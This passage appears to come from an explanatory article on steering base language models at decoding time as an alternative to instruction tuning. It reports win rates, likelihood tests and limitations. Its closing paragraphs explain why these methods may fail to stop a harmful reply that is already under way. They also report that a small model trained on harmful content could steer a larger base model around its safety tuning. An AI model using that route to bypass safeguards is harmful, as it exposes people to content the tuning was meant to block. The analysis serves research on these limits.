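The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the reply, penalise repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts throughout the reply. The 15 include "I", "should" and the symbol "<", which also begins the markers that separate the user's text from the reply. Changing the symbol's probability may help keep the model from starting another turn.

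With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, up from 2.4 percent without them, according to an automatic judge that adjusts for length. Equally good models would each win 50 percent, so the model with the rules was sometimes a usable assistant but still worse than the tuned version.

None of the rules refers to what the user asked, so the base model must already link requests to suitable replies. Another of the team's tests supports this. The base model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's proper response than to the response for some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the tuned model.

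Hewitt and colleagues also found that tuning on almost any kind of answer can bring out this ability. A model tuned on responses without the instructions won 43.3 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. One tuned only on maths problems won 23.7 percent, about the same as the rules, but one tuned on chess games won 2.1 percent.

Two of the three rules stop the model from repeating itself and from running on, which are common failures of base models but not matters of style in the usual sense. The overall win rate doesn't show how much the 15 words contribute. Llama-2's pretraining may also have included instructions and responses, which would make the result less surprising.

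### What these methods may leave out

Steering most clearly falls short on skills that the developer teaches during tuning. In maths, Nudging did worse than a small tuned Llama-3 model, and W recovered less than half of the chat model's gain. Steering with a code model did worse than using that model alone. Later studies, including *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, have applied similar methods to reasoning, but they used a strong reasoning model as the helper, and a developer still has to train that model.

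The results above are also limited to single requests, and Mitchell and colleagues deliberately excluded longer dialogues. URIAL's prompt did worst on follow-up questions, so a good score on a first answer isn't enough to show that a module can replace tuning in a chat assistant. Fei and colleagues tested only English and say they haven't thoroughly evaluated bias, invented facts or differences in people's values.

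The safety tests mostly used direct requests, and the way these methods work gives reason to doubt that they would stop a harmful reply that has already started. Nudging uses the small model only when the base model is uncertain, so it would not interrupt a harmful answer that the base model is continuing confidently. Proxy tuning uses the small model at every token, but adds only the difference between the small tuned and base models. Qi and colleagues found that this difference shrinks after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, for the same 7B pair that Liu and colleagues used.

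A helper can also make a base model less safe. Fei and colleagues warn that someone could train a small model to produce harmful content and use it to steer a much larger one. Anyone with access to a capable base model could then change its behaviour without tuning it.
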